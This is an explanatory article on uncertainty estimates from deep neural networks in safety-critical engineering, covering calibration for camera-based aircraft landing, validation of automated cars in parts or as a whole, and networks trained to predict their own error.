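# Uncertainty estimates from deep networks in safety-critical engineering, and validation in parts

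## Why engineers need to know how wrong a network may be

A deep neural network uses millions of parameters, fitted to examples during training, to turn an input such as a camera image into an output such as a position. Engineers build these networks into aircraft, cars and medical devices because nobody can write explicit rules for finding a runway or a pedestrian in a picture. The outputs are usually close to the truth but occasionally far from it. An uncertainty estimate is an additional output that expresses how far off the prediction may be. It can be a probability, a distribution over possible values, or a set of values that should contain the true one. Uncertainty quantification is the study of how to produce and check these estimates.

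When an aircraft is on final approach, a network can compute from a camera image of the runway how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline. The pilot or automatic controller then has a few seconds to decide whether to land or go around (climb away and try again), and needs to know how wrong the network may be. Going around uses extra fuel and time, but people may die if the aircraft runs off the side of the runway. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, describes the same choice and notes that the controller has to weigh the consequences of failure against the likelihood of an erroneous prediction.

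### The rule for landing or going around

That weighing has a simple form. Let p be the probability that the aircraft leaves the runway if it lands, C the cost of a go-around and A the cost of an accident. Landing has an expected cost of p × A. Going around costs C whatever would have happened on the ground (assuming that the go-around itself is safe). So the aircraft should go around whenever

p > C / A.

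Meteorologists use the same comparison to decide when a storm warning justifies a costly precaution. They call the right-hand fraction the cost-loss ratio.

Suppose an accident costs 1,000 times as much as a go-around, so the threshold is 0.001. The network places the aircraft right of the centreline, 15 m from the right-hand edge, with the left-hand edge too far away to matter. It also outputs a standard deviation of 4.5 m for its error. If the errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the right-hand edge is 3.33 standard deviations away, and the probability that the aircraft is beyond it is about 0.0004. This is below the threshold, so the aircraft should land under the rule.

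Now suppose the true standard deviation of the errors is 5.4 m, 20% larger than the network's output implies. The edge is then only 2.78 standard deviations away, the probability is about 0.0027, and under the rule the aircraft should go around. Over 10,000 approaches like this one, going around every time would cost 10,000 units. Landing every time would cost about 4,300 if the stated 4.5 m were right, but about 27,000 if the true figure is 5.4 m. The fault is entirely in the stated standard deviation, which is 0.9 m too small; the position estimate may be as good as anyone could get from that image.

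A modest error in the standard deviation thus becomes a sixfold error in the probability, and this factor grows as the stakes rise. With a cost ratio of one to a million, the aircraft needs a margin of 4.75 stated standard deviations before it may land. The same 20% understatement raises the true probability from one in a million to about 37 in a million. Real errors may also have fatter tails than a Gaussian, so even a correct standard deviation could give too small a probability.

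One can object to the rule because it allows enough saved go-arounds to outweigh an accident. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, considers someone who cares only about the worst outcome that will occur, and so takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above zero. By that standard no aircraft would ever land, because a Gaussian tail never reaches zero. A regulator who sets a maximum tolerable probability of an accident avoids putting a price on lives, but still has to compare p with that maximum, and so needs p to be right.

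"On the runway" is by far the most probable answer in both versions of the example, so knowing the most probable answer is not enough to make the decision. Rudner and Toner (2024) make the same point in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* with a network that reads eye scans. A doctor would probably decide differently about further tests for a patient with a 0.1% chance of retinal disease and for one with a 30% chance, but a plain classifier would label neither scan as diseased.

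A network's uncertainty estimate often goes to other software before it reaches any decision. Many aircraft and robots combine their sensors in a Kalman filter, which averages several estimates of the same quantity and weights each by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). If the camera's stated standard deviation is 4.5 m and that of a second, independent sensor is 9 m, the filter gives the camera a weight of 0.8 and the other sensor 0.2, and reports a combined standard deviation of about 4 m. But if the camera's true standard deviation for this image is 18 m, the weights should be reversed. Because the filter still uses the original weights, the combined estimate has a true standard deviation of about 14.5 m, which is worse than using the second sensor alone. This is why *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026), which feeds camera positions to such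 a filter during landing, calls uncertainty quantification "a functional requirement rather than a diagnostic add-on".

### Calibration and sharpness

The property missing from the 4.5 m is calibration: agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events given 90% should happen about 90% of the time. For a network that outputs a whole distribution, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, write the condition in terms of quantiles. The quantile q(ρ) of a predicted distribution is the value below which the distribution places a share ρ of its probability. Predictions are calibrated if

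Pr( y ≤ q(ρ) ) ≈ ρ for every ρ between 0 and 1,

where y is the true value. With a stated standard deviation of 4.5 m, the 0.9 quantile lies 5.8 m to the right of the estimated position, so on nine approaches in ten the aircraft should really be to the left of that point. The same has to hold for the quantiles at 0.5, at 0.999 and everywhere between.

Engineers often check only the coverage of an interval, which is the share of cases in which the true value lies inside it. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, point out that a model can have the right coverage at one level and be miscalibrated at others. A small shortfall at a common level can hide a large one further out. In the runway example, the network's 95% interval extends 8.8 m to either side. Because the true errors have a standard deviation of 5.4 m, the interval would contain the aircraft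 about 90% of the time. Many people would call that a decent result, but the probability on which the landing depends is wrong by a factor of six.

Höltgen argues that calibration makes decisions turn out well because calibrated probabilities predict how many events in a group will occur, though not which ones. A probability of 0.0004 cannot be right or wrong about a single aircraft, which is either over the runway or not. He proves that if the stated probabilities add up to the number of events that actually happen in every group of cases with equal stakes, then the expected total utility equals the total that the decision-maker receives. If two policies both meet this condition, the one with the higher expected total therefore also has the higher actual total.

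He illustrates this with an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day costs 1 unit, getting wet without one costs 3, and the other two combinations cost nothing. The expected costs of carrying and not carrying it are equal when the probability of rain is 0.25. The threshold is a quarter rather than a third because carrying an umbrella costs nothing on a wet day, whereas a go-around always costs the same. If it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on 10% of the days with a 10% forecast and so on, then a threshold of 0.25 gives the lowest actual cost as well as the lowest expected cost. Someone with different costs can use the same forecast with a different threshold.

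Calibration by itself can still be worthless. *Refinement revisited* compares two forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days.

Forecaster A gives a 50% chance of rain every day. Forecaster B gives 100% on some days and 0% on the others, and is always right. Both are calibrated, but *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) calls A's forecasts useless. With Höltgen's losses, someone who relies on A carries an umbrella every day and loses half a unit a day on average, while someone who relies on B loses nothing.

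A runway network could also make a constant forecast by ignoring the image and always outputting the centreline, with a standard deviation equal to the scatter of past approaches. It would be calibrated over all approaches, but the rule would then always give the same decision, either land or go around, whatever the camera showed. The constant forecast lacks sharpness, which is the narrowness of the stated distributions, whether or not they are right. Valentin and colleagues measure sharpness by the predicted standard deviation. Forecasters want both properties, but calibration comes first. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) gives the principle, which goes back to the statistician Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues, as maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

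A proper scoring rule combines the two in one number. It scores probabilistic predictions so that the expected score is best when the forecaster states the true probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. If the true chance of rain is 30%, a forecast of 30% scores 0.21 on average. Forecasts of 10% and 50% both score 0.25, so being too confident or too cautious worsens the score. Of the two forecasters above, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0. For continuous quantities such as a position, the usual choice is the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the predicted distribution has a high density at the true value.

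In safety work, an error in one direction can do more harm than an equal error in the other. If the network had output 5.4 m when the truth was 4.5 m, the aircraft would have gone around unnecessarily, at a loss of about 0.6 units per approach. The opposite error loses about 1.7 units. Valentin therefore replaces the equality in the definition with an inequality, so an interval with a stated probability of 90% must contain the truth at least 90% of the time. This condition allows underconfidence but not overconfidence. A network with absurdly wide intervals would also satisfy it, so sharpness still needs a separate check.

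### Right on average, wrong at dusk

The definitions so far are marginal, meaning they hold on average over all inputs. Conditional calibration holds within each kind of input, such as night or fog, and the two can differ greatly. Valentin constructs an example with five kinds of input, numbered 1 to 5. Kind 3 is common, kinds 2 and 4 are less so, and kinds 1 and 5 are rare. Within each kind, the true values have a variance of 1 around a mean that rises from −2 for kind 1 to +2 for kind 5. A model that ignores the input and always predicts a distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 is almost perfectly calibrated over the whole mixture.

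Its 68% interval runs from about −1.4 to +1.4. That interval contains the true value 84% of the time for the common kind 3, but only 28% of the time for the rare kinds 1 and 5. Excess caution in the ordinary cases offsets overconfidence in the unusual ones, so neither shows up in the average. Valentin worries about a network that is too cautious by day and too confident at dusk and dawn.

Höltgen's result shows when calibration within groups matters for a decision. In his example, marginal calibration is enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella, because rain is equally bad every day. If the stakes vary, for example with the wind, the probabilities have to be right within each group of cases with equal stakes. Runway excursions at night form one such group, because rescue takes longer.

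However, engineers cannot demand calibration for every single input. Haußmann and colleagues call conditional coverage at a fixed input typically unattainable without further assumptions, and if each group shrinks to a single case, the only calibrated forecast is one that predicts every outcome perfectly. As a compromise, Valentin proposes testing calibration separately for features that people can name, such as the time of day. The engineer must then choose the features, and any feature that nobody thought of goes untested.

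### Noise and ignorance

A network can be uncertain for two reasons, which call for different remedies. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data would not remove it. In a distant, blurred image of a runway, for example, several positions may fit the same pixels equally well. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data could reduce it. A network trained on few images of runways with snow on the verges has epistemic uncertainty about such runways, even when the image is sharp.

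The total variance of a prediction is the sum of an aleatoric part and an epistemic part. The aleatoric part is the scatter of outcomes that would remain if we knew the model's parameters exactly, and the epistemic part is the extra scatter that comes from not knowing them.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. Haußmann and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which is noise to someone who sees only the table but predictable in principle to someone who tracks every microscopic detail of the throw. They call only quantum events, such as radioactive decay, irreducible in the strict sense. Engineers can therefore remove some of what looks like noise by using a better sensor. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, the US National Academies (2025) advise developers to trace each source of aleatoric uncertainty and ask whether better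 sensors or better annotation of the training images would reduce it. They add that some will remain, since a camera cannot record what is around a corner. For epistemic uncertainty, they suggest plotting accuracy against the amount of training data. If this learning curve is still rising, more data will help.

### Acting on the uncertainty

Traditional safety engineering tries to remove as much uncertainty as it can. The National Academies argue that this aim is no longer enough once a system depends on imperfect sensing, and that such a system should hedge. For example, if a vehicle's vision system cannot identify an object 100 m ahead, the vehicle should slow down and move closer, which may allow the system to recognise the object. At night it could turn up its headlights. If the object is of an unfamiliar type and looks capable of moving, the vehicle should keep well clear of it. The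 report argues that the best policy will typically combine more sensing with more cautious action, and concludes that this requires learned components to provide calibrated representations of their uncertainty.

The aircraft in the landing rule had two options and a fixed probability, but the car can change the probability by slowing down, which gives it more time and a better picture. How much it should slow down depends on how uncertain the first picture was, because braking hard for every patch of shadow would itself be hazardous.

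In structural design, the decision is whether to run a detailed simulation or rely on a network's prediction. An engineer choosing the shape of a metal bracket can compute each candidate's peak stress with a simulation that runs for hours. She can also train a network on a few hundred simulated brackets and get an approximate answer at once. Suppose the permissible stress is 250 megapascals and the network predicts 230 for one candidate, with a standard deviation of 8. The probability that the simulation would show a stress above the limit is then about 0.6%. If a simulation costs 1 unit and a bracket that fails in testing costs 500, she should run the simulation whenever this probability exceeds 0.2%, as it does here. For a candidate at 220 megapascals with the same standard deviation, the probability is below 0.01% and she can skip it. Almost all of the uncertainty is epistemic, because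 the simulation gives the same answer each time, and she can add every new run to the training data. An overconfident network would lead her to skip simulations for candidates that need them. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) is a tutorial on methods for this field.

### Where the estimate enters a safety argument

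Researchers often cite safety as the reason for studying uncertainty but seldom say how the estimate makes anything safer. Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020), writing from within the car industry, made this complaint in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*. They treat safety as a property of an entire system, such as a car or an aircraft, and not of a network alone. Within that system, they see the uncertainty estimate as a fault detector that works during operation, much like the circuits that detect random hardware failures. Engineers first list the faults that matter, such as mistaking a car for a pedestrian. They then measure how many of those faults a high uncertainty value detects, and design a reaction for each.

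On this view, the continuous number is only a tool, because a fault either exists or doesn't. That fits the landing, where the choice is binary. It fits the car and the unidentified object less well, because speed can take any value and the National Academies want the response to vary with the doubt. A graded response also requires better uncertainty estimates. A fault detector works if bad predictions get higher uncertainty values than good ones, whatever the values are, while a rule that weighs consequences needs the probabilities to be right.

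Safety engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means showing that a part or a system meets its specification, and validation means showing that a system is fit for its intended use, which here means safe enough in operation. For example, a landing network could pass verification against a specification that omits wet runways, but the aircraft would still fail validation.

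A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is specified to work. The National Academies give the example of a driver-assistance system that operates only on freeways, by day and in good weather. A claim that a network's uncertainty estimates are calibrated also needs a stated range of conditions, because the frequencies that support it come from a particular range and may not hold outside it.

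A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, builds on this idea by requiring evidence and reasoning for every safety claim. For the camera landing, the top-level claim would be that the whole aircraft leaves the runway on no more than a given share of landings. A lower-level claim would be that the network's 4.5 m is calibrated. This claim concerns only one part, and engineers can test it on recorded images without flying.

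## Two ways to validate a system: in parts or as a whole

Tests on recorded images cover only one part of the aircraft, but the passengers' safety depends on the whole aircraft. One way to close this gap is functional decomposition, in which engineers split a function into parts with defined interfaces, test each part alone, and use the results to argue that the whole system works. An interface is the quantity that one part passes to the next, such as a position with its standard deviation. The alternative is to judge the system only as a whole, by how it lands or drives. Much of the debate between these two approaches concerns automated cars.

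### Too far to drive, too many cases to test

The most direct way to validate a car as a whole is to drive it and count the accidents. Fatal accidents are rare, so the car has to be driven very far. In 2016 Wachenfeld and Winner estimated a distance of about 6.6 billion km for a German motorway pilot, a system that drives by itself on the Autobahn but can ask a person to take over. Their figure assumes the system is twice as safe as a human driver, measured by fatal accidents. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 100 km/h would need 75 years. For a car that can drive anywhere in the United States, Kalra and Paddock estimated up to 11 billion miles. The developers would also have to repeat the test whenever they changed the system.

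Nearly all of that distance would be uneventful. Engineers can avoid driving most of it by collecting situations likely to cause trouble, such as another car cutting in, and reproducing them in simulation or on a test track. Each scenario has parameters, such as the speed of the other car or the position of the sun, and a test case fixes a value for every parameter. The number of possible test cases is the product of the number of values for each parameter, so it grows very quickly as parameters are added.

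A landing scenario with 36 directions of the sun, 10 heights of the sun, 6 crosswinds, 5 levels of fog and 4 runway surfaces has 43,200 combinations, and a realistic scenario has many more than five parameters. In 2019 Christian Amersbach and Hermann Winner, engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, counted about 10^31 combinations for motorway driving.

Testers therefore settle for t-wise coverage, in which every combination of values of any t parameters occurs in at least one test. With 2-wise coverage, the landing scenario needs at least 360 tests, because each of the 36 directions of the sun has to occur with each of the 10 heights. Every other pair of parameters has fewer combinations, and a well-designed suite can fit them into the same 360 tests. With 3-wise coverage, the minimum is 36 × 10 × 6 = 2,160. Amersbach and Winner estimate the size of a test suite this way, by multiplying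 the numbers of values of the t parameters that have the most.

The right value of t depends on how many conditions must coincide for the system to fail. In 2004, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined error reports from various fields and found no failure that needed more than six. Amersbach and Winner had no such data for automated driving, so they calculated with t = 3 as the best case and t = 10 as the worst.

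### Testing in layers

To bring the numbers down, Amersbach and Winner test a driving system in six functional layers, adapted from an analysis of the human driving task. Layer 0 covers the information that can reach the sensors. A parked lorry, for example, may hide a pedestrian. Layer 1 is the sensors and their raw data, and layer 2 is the software that turns these data into a list of surrounding objects. Layer 3 interprets the situation and predicts what other road users will do, layer 4 plans a manoeuvre, and layer 5 carries it out.

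Each layer needs its own failure criterion, which engineers derive from the criterion for the whole car. They can do this with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

For example, a car at 100 km/h has to stop for a stationary obstacle. If its brakes slow it at 6 m/s², it needs 64 m to stop. It travels another 14 m if half a second passes between the report of the obstacle and the start of braking. The criterion for the whole car is that it must not hit an obstacle it could have avoided. For the layers, this means perception has to report the obstacle at a distance of at least 78 m, the planner has to command full braking within half a second, and the brakes have to reach 6 m/s². Testers can then check the planner by giving it an invented obstacle at 78 m, without using a camera.

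Splitting the system can shrink the test suite because most parameters affect only some of the layers. In the landing scenario, the sun and the fog affect perception, and the crosswind affects control. The runway surface affects both, since wet tarmac looks different and changes the braking. With 3-wise coverage, perception needs 36 × 10 × 5 = 1,800 tests and control needs 6 × 4 = 24, for a total of 1,824, compared with 2,160 for the whole system. With 2-wise coverage, the split increases the total from 360 to 384, because perception still needs 360 tests and control adds 24. Amersbach and Winner found that, for motorway driving, splitting the parameters this way roughly halved the suite at high coverage and enlarged it at low coverage. They add that testing one layer probably takes less effort than testing the whole car.

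A larger saving comes from the assumption that simpler parts fail through combinations of fewer conditions. If perception and control each need only 2-wise coverage while the whole aircraft needs 3-wise coverage, 384 tests replace 2,160. In the motorway study, covering combinations of one fewer condition cut the test suite by about a factor of ten.

Similar scenarios can also share their perception tests. Following a car and changing lanes on the same motorway involve the same positions of the sun, so testers can examine perception once, in a combined scenario. This more than halved the size of the test suite at low coverage, but enlarged it from 9-wise coverage upwards because the combined scenario has more parameters with many values.

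Amersbach and Winner applied all three effects to nine scenarios. Eight came from PEGASUS, a German research project on the approval of automated driving, and the ninth represents a crash of a Tesla Model S in Switzerland in 2016. The effects reduced the number of tests from 6.8 million to 50,000 at 3-wise coverage, and from 6.7 × 10^14 to 3.1 × 10^13 at 10-wise coverage. If each test takes one second of simulation, a single processor can run 50,000 tests in 14 hours, but 3.1 × 10^13 tests would take a million processors a year.

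Splitting the system thus reduces the number of tests by a factor of between 20 and 130, but the choice of t changes it by a factor of several hundred million. Amersbach and Winner also had to assume the parameters and the number of steps for each. They argue that other choices would change the absolute numbers but hardly affect the comparison. However, the comparison depends on the assumption that a part needs lower coverage than the whole. At 10-wise coverage, this assumption seems to account for most of the saving, since separating the parameters contributes only a factor of about two. Amersbach and Winner concede that somebody still has to prove that testing the layers separately can fully replace testing the complete system.

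In *Functional Decomposition Approach*, Amersbach (2020) developed the idea into a four-step method: define independent layers and their interfaces, set criteria for each layer, allocate the parameters to the layers, and generate the tests. His estimate of the saving stayed about the same, at up to two orders of magnitude. He left open how much coverage is necessary and how finely to divide continuous parameters such as speed, so the absolute number of tests remains unknown.

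Engineers can also easily allocate parameters wrongly, for example by deciding that the sun affects only perception. A low sun may make a detected car vanish from the object list and reappear several times a second, and these errors reach the planner even though it has no camera. If testers have only given the planner steady detections, nobody knows whether it will repeatedly brake and release the brakes. Its tests therefore need to include the errors that perception really makes, which somebody has to describe at the interface.

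Testing in parts would have advantages even if it saved no tests. Klamann (2024), in *Ansätze für eine modulare Absicherung hochautomatisierter Fahrzeuge* (approaches to the modular safety assurance of highly automated vehicles), points out that a manufacturer could use the same approved module in several vehicle models. If one module changed, the others would stay approved. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* applies similar reasoning within a single network. It adds an uncertainty output to a finished runway detector without changing the detector's parameters, partly because any change in the detector's predictions may require renewed evaluation or certification.

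### What a learned part can guarantee

The braking example sets an exact requirement of 78 m, but no developer can guarantee that a network will report every obstacle at that distance, because nobody can list all the images it will receive. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, is based on the assumption that engineers can specify every function. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) reports that this assumption does not hold for perception. Engineers cannot fully specify what the network should do beyond defining its training set, so they cannot fully verify it.

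Engineers can still give a learned part a statistical contract, which states what the part guarantees at its interface as long as its inputs meet certain conditions. For the landing network, the contract might state that, by day, with a clean camera and the runway in view, the true position lies within 3.33 times the network's stated standard deviation of the estimate on at least 99.9% of approaches. One team can check this on recorded images with known positions. Another team can test the controller with thousands of simulated positions, drawing the errors from the stated distribution and counting the wrong decisions. Neither team needs the other's part, but the controller's results hold only if the network's stated standard deviations are right.

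Amersbach and Winner do not take this step from fixed criteria to statistical ones, but Czarnecki and Salay (2018) take it for cars in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, without using the word "contract". They treat perception as a kind of measurement. Engineers who measure physical quantities have largely stopped expressing accuracy as a number, because nobody knows the true value, and they estimate uncertainty instead. Czarnecki and Salay want the same for perception. Developers would work out what a wrong perception could cause in each situation in the operational design domain, then derive which facts the car has to perceive and how uncertain it may be about them. For example, a car may be very unsure about slight roughness in the road, but not about a large pothole.

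A perception system can meet such a bound in two ways. For each image, it can output either a distribution or a single value, to which the engineers attach an uncertainty from their test results. The second way is simpler, but it uses the same uncertainty for good and bad images, so that uncertainty can be right only on average.

Czarnecki and Salay also list seven sources of uncertainty that developers have to control. One is the definition of the object, since the people who label training images may disagree about who counts as a pedestrian. Another is a camera mounted slightly differently in the finished car than during data collection. They report no experiments in this position paper and leave the methods for controlling these sources to later work.

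Valentin and colleagues reach a similar requirement by considering the components that use a network's output. A learned component is usually part of a larger system, so its output has to fit the assumptions built into the other components. Their example is the Kalman filter, whose equations require Gaussian white noise with a known variance. If the network outputs only a position, somebody has to guess the variance.

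"White" means that the errors in successive images are unrelated, and calibration does not ensure this. Suppose the camera takes ten images in a second while the aircraft holds its position, and each image gives a position estimate whose true and stated standard deviations are both 4.5 m. If the errors are unrelated, the average of the ten estimates has a standard deviation of 1.4 m. But if a shadow along the runway edge shifts all ten estimates by the same amount, the average is no better than a single estimate. The filter still computes 1.4 m, which is too small even though all ten distributions were calibrated. A contract for a filter therefore has to cover how errors persist over time.

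The Gaussian requirement can also conflict with how the errors are actually distributed. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* offers its uncertainty output in two versions, one using a Gaussian and the other a Student-t distribution, which has fatter tails. The Student-t version matches the real errors best in the paper's experiments with everyday photographs. The Gaussian version exists because most downstream software takes a covariance matrix as input, which holds the variances and the correlation of the two image coordinates. An engineer who chooses the Gaussian version gives up some accuracy in the tails so that the next part can use the output.

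### Variables inside the network that engineers can test

A contract on the network's output does not explain how the network produced it. Valentin regards this as a serious obstacle to certification. In traditional software, certifiers can follow the possible paths of execution and check intermediate results against known physics, but a network has millions of intermediate values with no individual meaning. The network may also have learned a spurious correlation. If most training images with the aircraft left of the centreline come from an airport with a red hangar, the network may rely partly on the hangar to estimate the aircraft's position. It could then pass a test on images from the same airports and fail at a new one.

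He therefore proposes structuring the network around a few interpretable intermediate variables. An encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers. Some of these represent what the system has to predict, here the aircraft's sideways offset and its heading relative to the runway. The others represent everything that should not affect the prediction, such as the time of day or the choice of runway. A decoder rebuilds the image from the full list. A linear or nearly linear function computes the final prediction from only the numbers for offset and heading.

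Engineers can test these numbers one by one. To check the offset, they fit a linear model that predicts the true offset from all the encoded numbers, and use a t-test to confirm that only one contributes. They then repeat the test with the time of day as the target, and the numbers for offset and heading should not contribute. They can also change one number slightly, have the decoder draw the new image, and check that the runway moves smoothly while the weather stays the same. In flight, the aircraft's speed limits how far the offset can change between consecutive images. For instance, at a sideways speed of 2 m/s and ten images a second, a jump of 3 m must be an error.

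The t-tests provide weaker evidence than this may suggest. A linear model can miss a non-linear influence of the time of day, and a test on a small sample may fail to detect a real influence. The network also cannot learn meaningful variables from the data alone, and Valentin cites a proof by Locatello and colleagues that this is impossible in general. A later method by the same group needs pairs of images in which known features change and the others stay constant. Engineers can easily produce such pairs in a simulator, but they cannot photograph a real runway at noon and at dusk with everything else unchanged.

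Valentin and colleagues later chose a simpler intermediate variable: the positions of the runway's corners in the image, which anyone can check by looking at the picture. Their network finds the corners, and ordinary geometry then computes the aircraft's position from the corners' known locations.

### The case for treating the system as a whole

Valentin himself notes that networks trained end to end, from input to final output, often outperform more traditional methods in fields such as computer vision. Several companies now train driving networks this way. End-to-end training has a plausible advantage because every interface an engineer designs discards information.

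The usual interface between perception and planning in a car is a list of objects, as Hoss and colleagues describe, with an entry for each road user or other movable thing. The entry for a man at the kerb might give his position, his speed and the class "pedestrian", but not that he is looking at his phone or that a ball has just rolled past him into the road. A human driver would slow down. Engineers can add a field for the direction of a person's gaze, but then they have to define it, label it in thousands of images and test it, and the new field would still not cover the ball. An end-to-end network can use anything in the picture that helps it drive well, including things nobody thought to name.

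The landing system has the same weakness. A position with a standard deviation cannot express uncertainty about which of two parallel runways, 200 m apart, the aircraft is lined up with. If both are equally likely, the mean position lies on the grass between them. Valentin excludes this case by assumption and gives an image with two adjacent runways as his counterexample. A developer could change the interface to carry several possible positions, but the filter behind it would no longer work as designed.

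A further objection is that the importance of a perception error depends on what the planner does with it. A 3 m error in an aircraft's estimated position is harmless in the middle of a wide runway but may be fatal near the edge. A 1 m error in the position of a car far behind changes nothing, but the same error for a cyclist alongside may cause a collision. A perception network trained on its own typically receives the same penalty for both. When it is trained jointly with the planner, the penalty depends on the quality of the driving, so the network learns to be precise where errors would affect the driving.

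For the same reason, engineers cannot set a criterion for perception without knowing the planner. In the braking example, perception had to report the obstacle at 78 m. If the planner brakes more gently for the passengers' comfort, at 4 m/s², perception has to report it at 110 m, which is 40% farther, with the same camera and network. This undermines Klamann's hope that manufacturers can move a module from one model to another without approving it again. Hoss and colleagues consider it an open question when a car perceives its environment "well enough", which test scenarios to choose, and where to get the true values for comparison.

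Czarnecki and Salay offer a partial answer, since their bounds vary with the driving situation. An engineer can require a precise position for the cyclist and allow a rough one for the car behind. But each situation needs its own bound and enough test data to check it, and every bound still assumes the planner's behaviour is known. The contract could state the planner's minimum deceleration as a condition. The module could then be reused, but only in cars that brake at least that hard.

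Splitting a system can also introduce errors, for example when two teams understand the same interface differently. If one team measures distances from the front bumper and the other from the rear axle, both parts may pass their tests and the car may still stop too late. Klamann devotes one of the three branches of his safety argument to such mistakes. To prevent them, he proposes describing each interface in detail, including its format, its meaning, the factors that influence it and its effects on other parts. Although he strongly advocates testing in parts, he still had to test the assembled vehicle when he tried the modular approach on the prototypes of UNICARagil, a German research project. His appendices list integration tests that the automated driving function failed and goals of the safety argument that he could not resolve.

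### Counting crashes

Supporters of whole-system testing can point to evidence that avoids these difficulties. If a fleet of driverless cars has covered a large distance on public roads, its crash record covers the sensors, software, interfaces and traffic together. Nobody has to decide in advance which parameters matter or what counts as good perception. The record also includes combinations of conditions that no tester would have thought of, about as often as passengers will meet them.

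The billions of kilometres are also less of an obstacle than they seem, because that figure applies to fatal accidents, and crashes with injuries are more frequent. The precision of a crash rate depends mainly on the number of crashes. If injury crashes are 50 times as common as fatal ones, then the injury crash rate can be estimated as precisely from about 130 million km as the fatal crash rate can from 6.6 billion km. A commercial fleet, unlike a test fleet, can earn money while it covers that distance. Operators of driverless taxis already compare their crash rates with those of human drivers.

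Estimating deaths from injuries, however, requires assuming that the ratio between them is roughly the same as for human drivers. A driverless car may avoid the many small collisions that inattentive people cause but, very rarely, fail to see a lorry across the road while travelling at full speed. Its injury rate would look excellent for a long time. The comparison also has to cover similar driving conditions, since a fleet that stays on city streets in mild weather may have fewer serious crashes than the average driver for that reason alone.

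A fleet record is also specific to the software that produced it. Suppose an operator covers 10 million km a month and retrains its network every month. After 13 months, its 130 million km come from 13 different networks. The operator can pool the months only by arguing that the changes were harmless. If the system has separate parts, engineers can at least show that a new planner left perception unchanged. Retraining an end-to-end network can change its behaviour anywhere, including in situations that the old version handled well. The operator can run the new version on stored recordings and compare its decisions with the old ones, but the recordings do not show how other drivers would have reacted to a different decision.

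The same problem arises after a crash. Valentin argues that engineers have to understand why a system failed before they put it back into service, so that they can reliably prevent similar failures. With an object list, an investigator can see whether the cyclist was missing from it or whether the planner failed to respond to her. With an end-to-end network, the developers can add the crash to the training data and confirm that the new version brakes in the same scene, but they still don't know whether it would brake for a cyclist in a different coat. Some jointly trained systems also output an object list, which helps the investigator. But if the planner also receives other signals from inside the network, the list may be correct while the decision depended on something else. Valentin's design avoids this because the final prediction can use only the variables that engineers have tested.

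The most basic limitation of a crash record is that it exists only after people have been exposed to the system. It can justify expanding a service, but carrying the first passengers has to be justified another way. A car company can start gradually, with a few vehicles at low speed and a safety driver on board. An aircraft manufacturer has less room to do this because even the first landing with passengers takes place at full speed.

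The manufacturer can, however, run the camera system on ordinary flights while the crew lands with other instruments, and record how far each estimate was from the aircraft's true position. Engineers call this shadow mode. It provides the main advantage of a field record, exposure to real weather, runways and dirt on the lens, at almost no risk. But since the camera system never controls the aircraft, these flights can't show how the complete system would have landed. They still test only one part, the network and the standard deviations it outputs.

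## Networks trained to predict their own error

Estimating a standard deviation takes the least computation when the network that makes the prediction also produces the estimate. Engineers give the network a second output for the likely size of its error, and it computes both outputs in a single pass. This suits the computers in aircraft and cars. A camera that takes ten images a second leaves 100 milliseconds to process each one, and a method that runs five networks on every image needs about five times the computation. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys the alternatives and finds that the computation generally increases as a method uses more separately trained networks and duplicates more of each one.

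The second output is difficult to train because the training data contain a true position for every image but no true standard deviation.

### Learning a standard deviation from position errors

In 1994 Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, found a way around this. They assume that the true value y follows a Gaussian distribution whose mean μ and variance σ² both depend on the input, and they let the network output both. The probability density of y is then

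(1 / √(2πσ²)) × exp( −(y − μ)² / (2σ²) ).

Training looks for the parameters that make the observed values most probable, which means minimising the sum of the negative logarithms of these densities. With e = y − μ for the error, each example contributes

L = ½ ln σ² + e² / (2σ²) + constant.

This is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. The first term penalises a large variance and the second penalises an error that is large relative to the variance. For a fixed error e, the derivative with respect to the variance is

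dL/dσ² = (σ² − e²) / (2σ⁴),

which is negative below σ² = e² and positive above it. The loss is therefore lowest when the variance equals the squared error.

Suppose the network places the aircraft 3 m from its true position. Leaving out the constant, a predicted standard deviation of 3 m gives a loss of 1.60, while 1 m gives 4.50 and 9 m gives 2.25. Understating the error by a factor of three therefore increases the loss much more than overstating it by the same factor, which is preferable for safety.

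The network can learn the typical size of the error for similar images, but it cannot predict each individual error, because if the image revealed the error, the network could correct the position instead. Over a group of images that the network treats alike, the best variance is the average of e². If four hazy images have errors of −6, −2, 3 and 5 m, the average square is 18.5 m² and the best standard deviation is 4.3 m. The network therefore learns to output a large standard deviation for the kinds of image on which its errors tend to be large.

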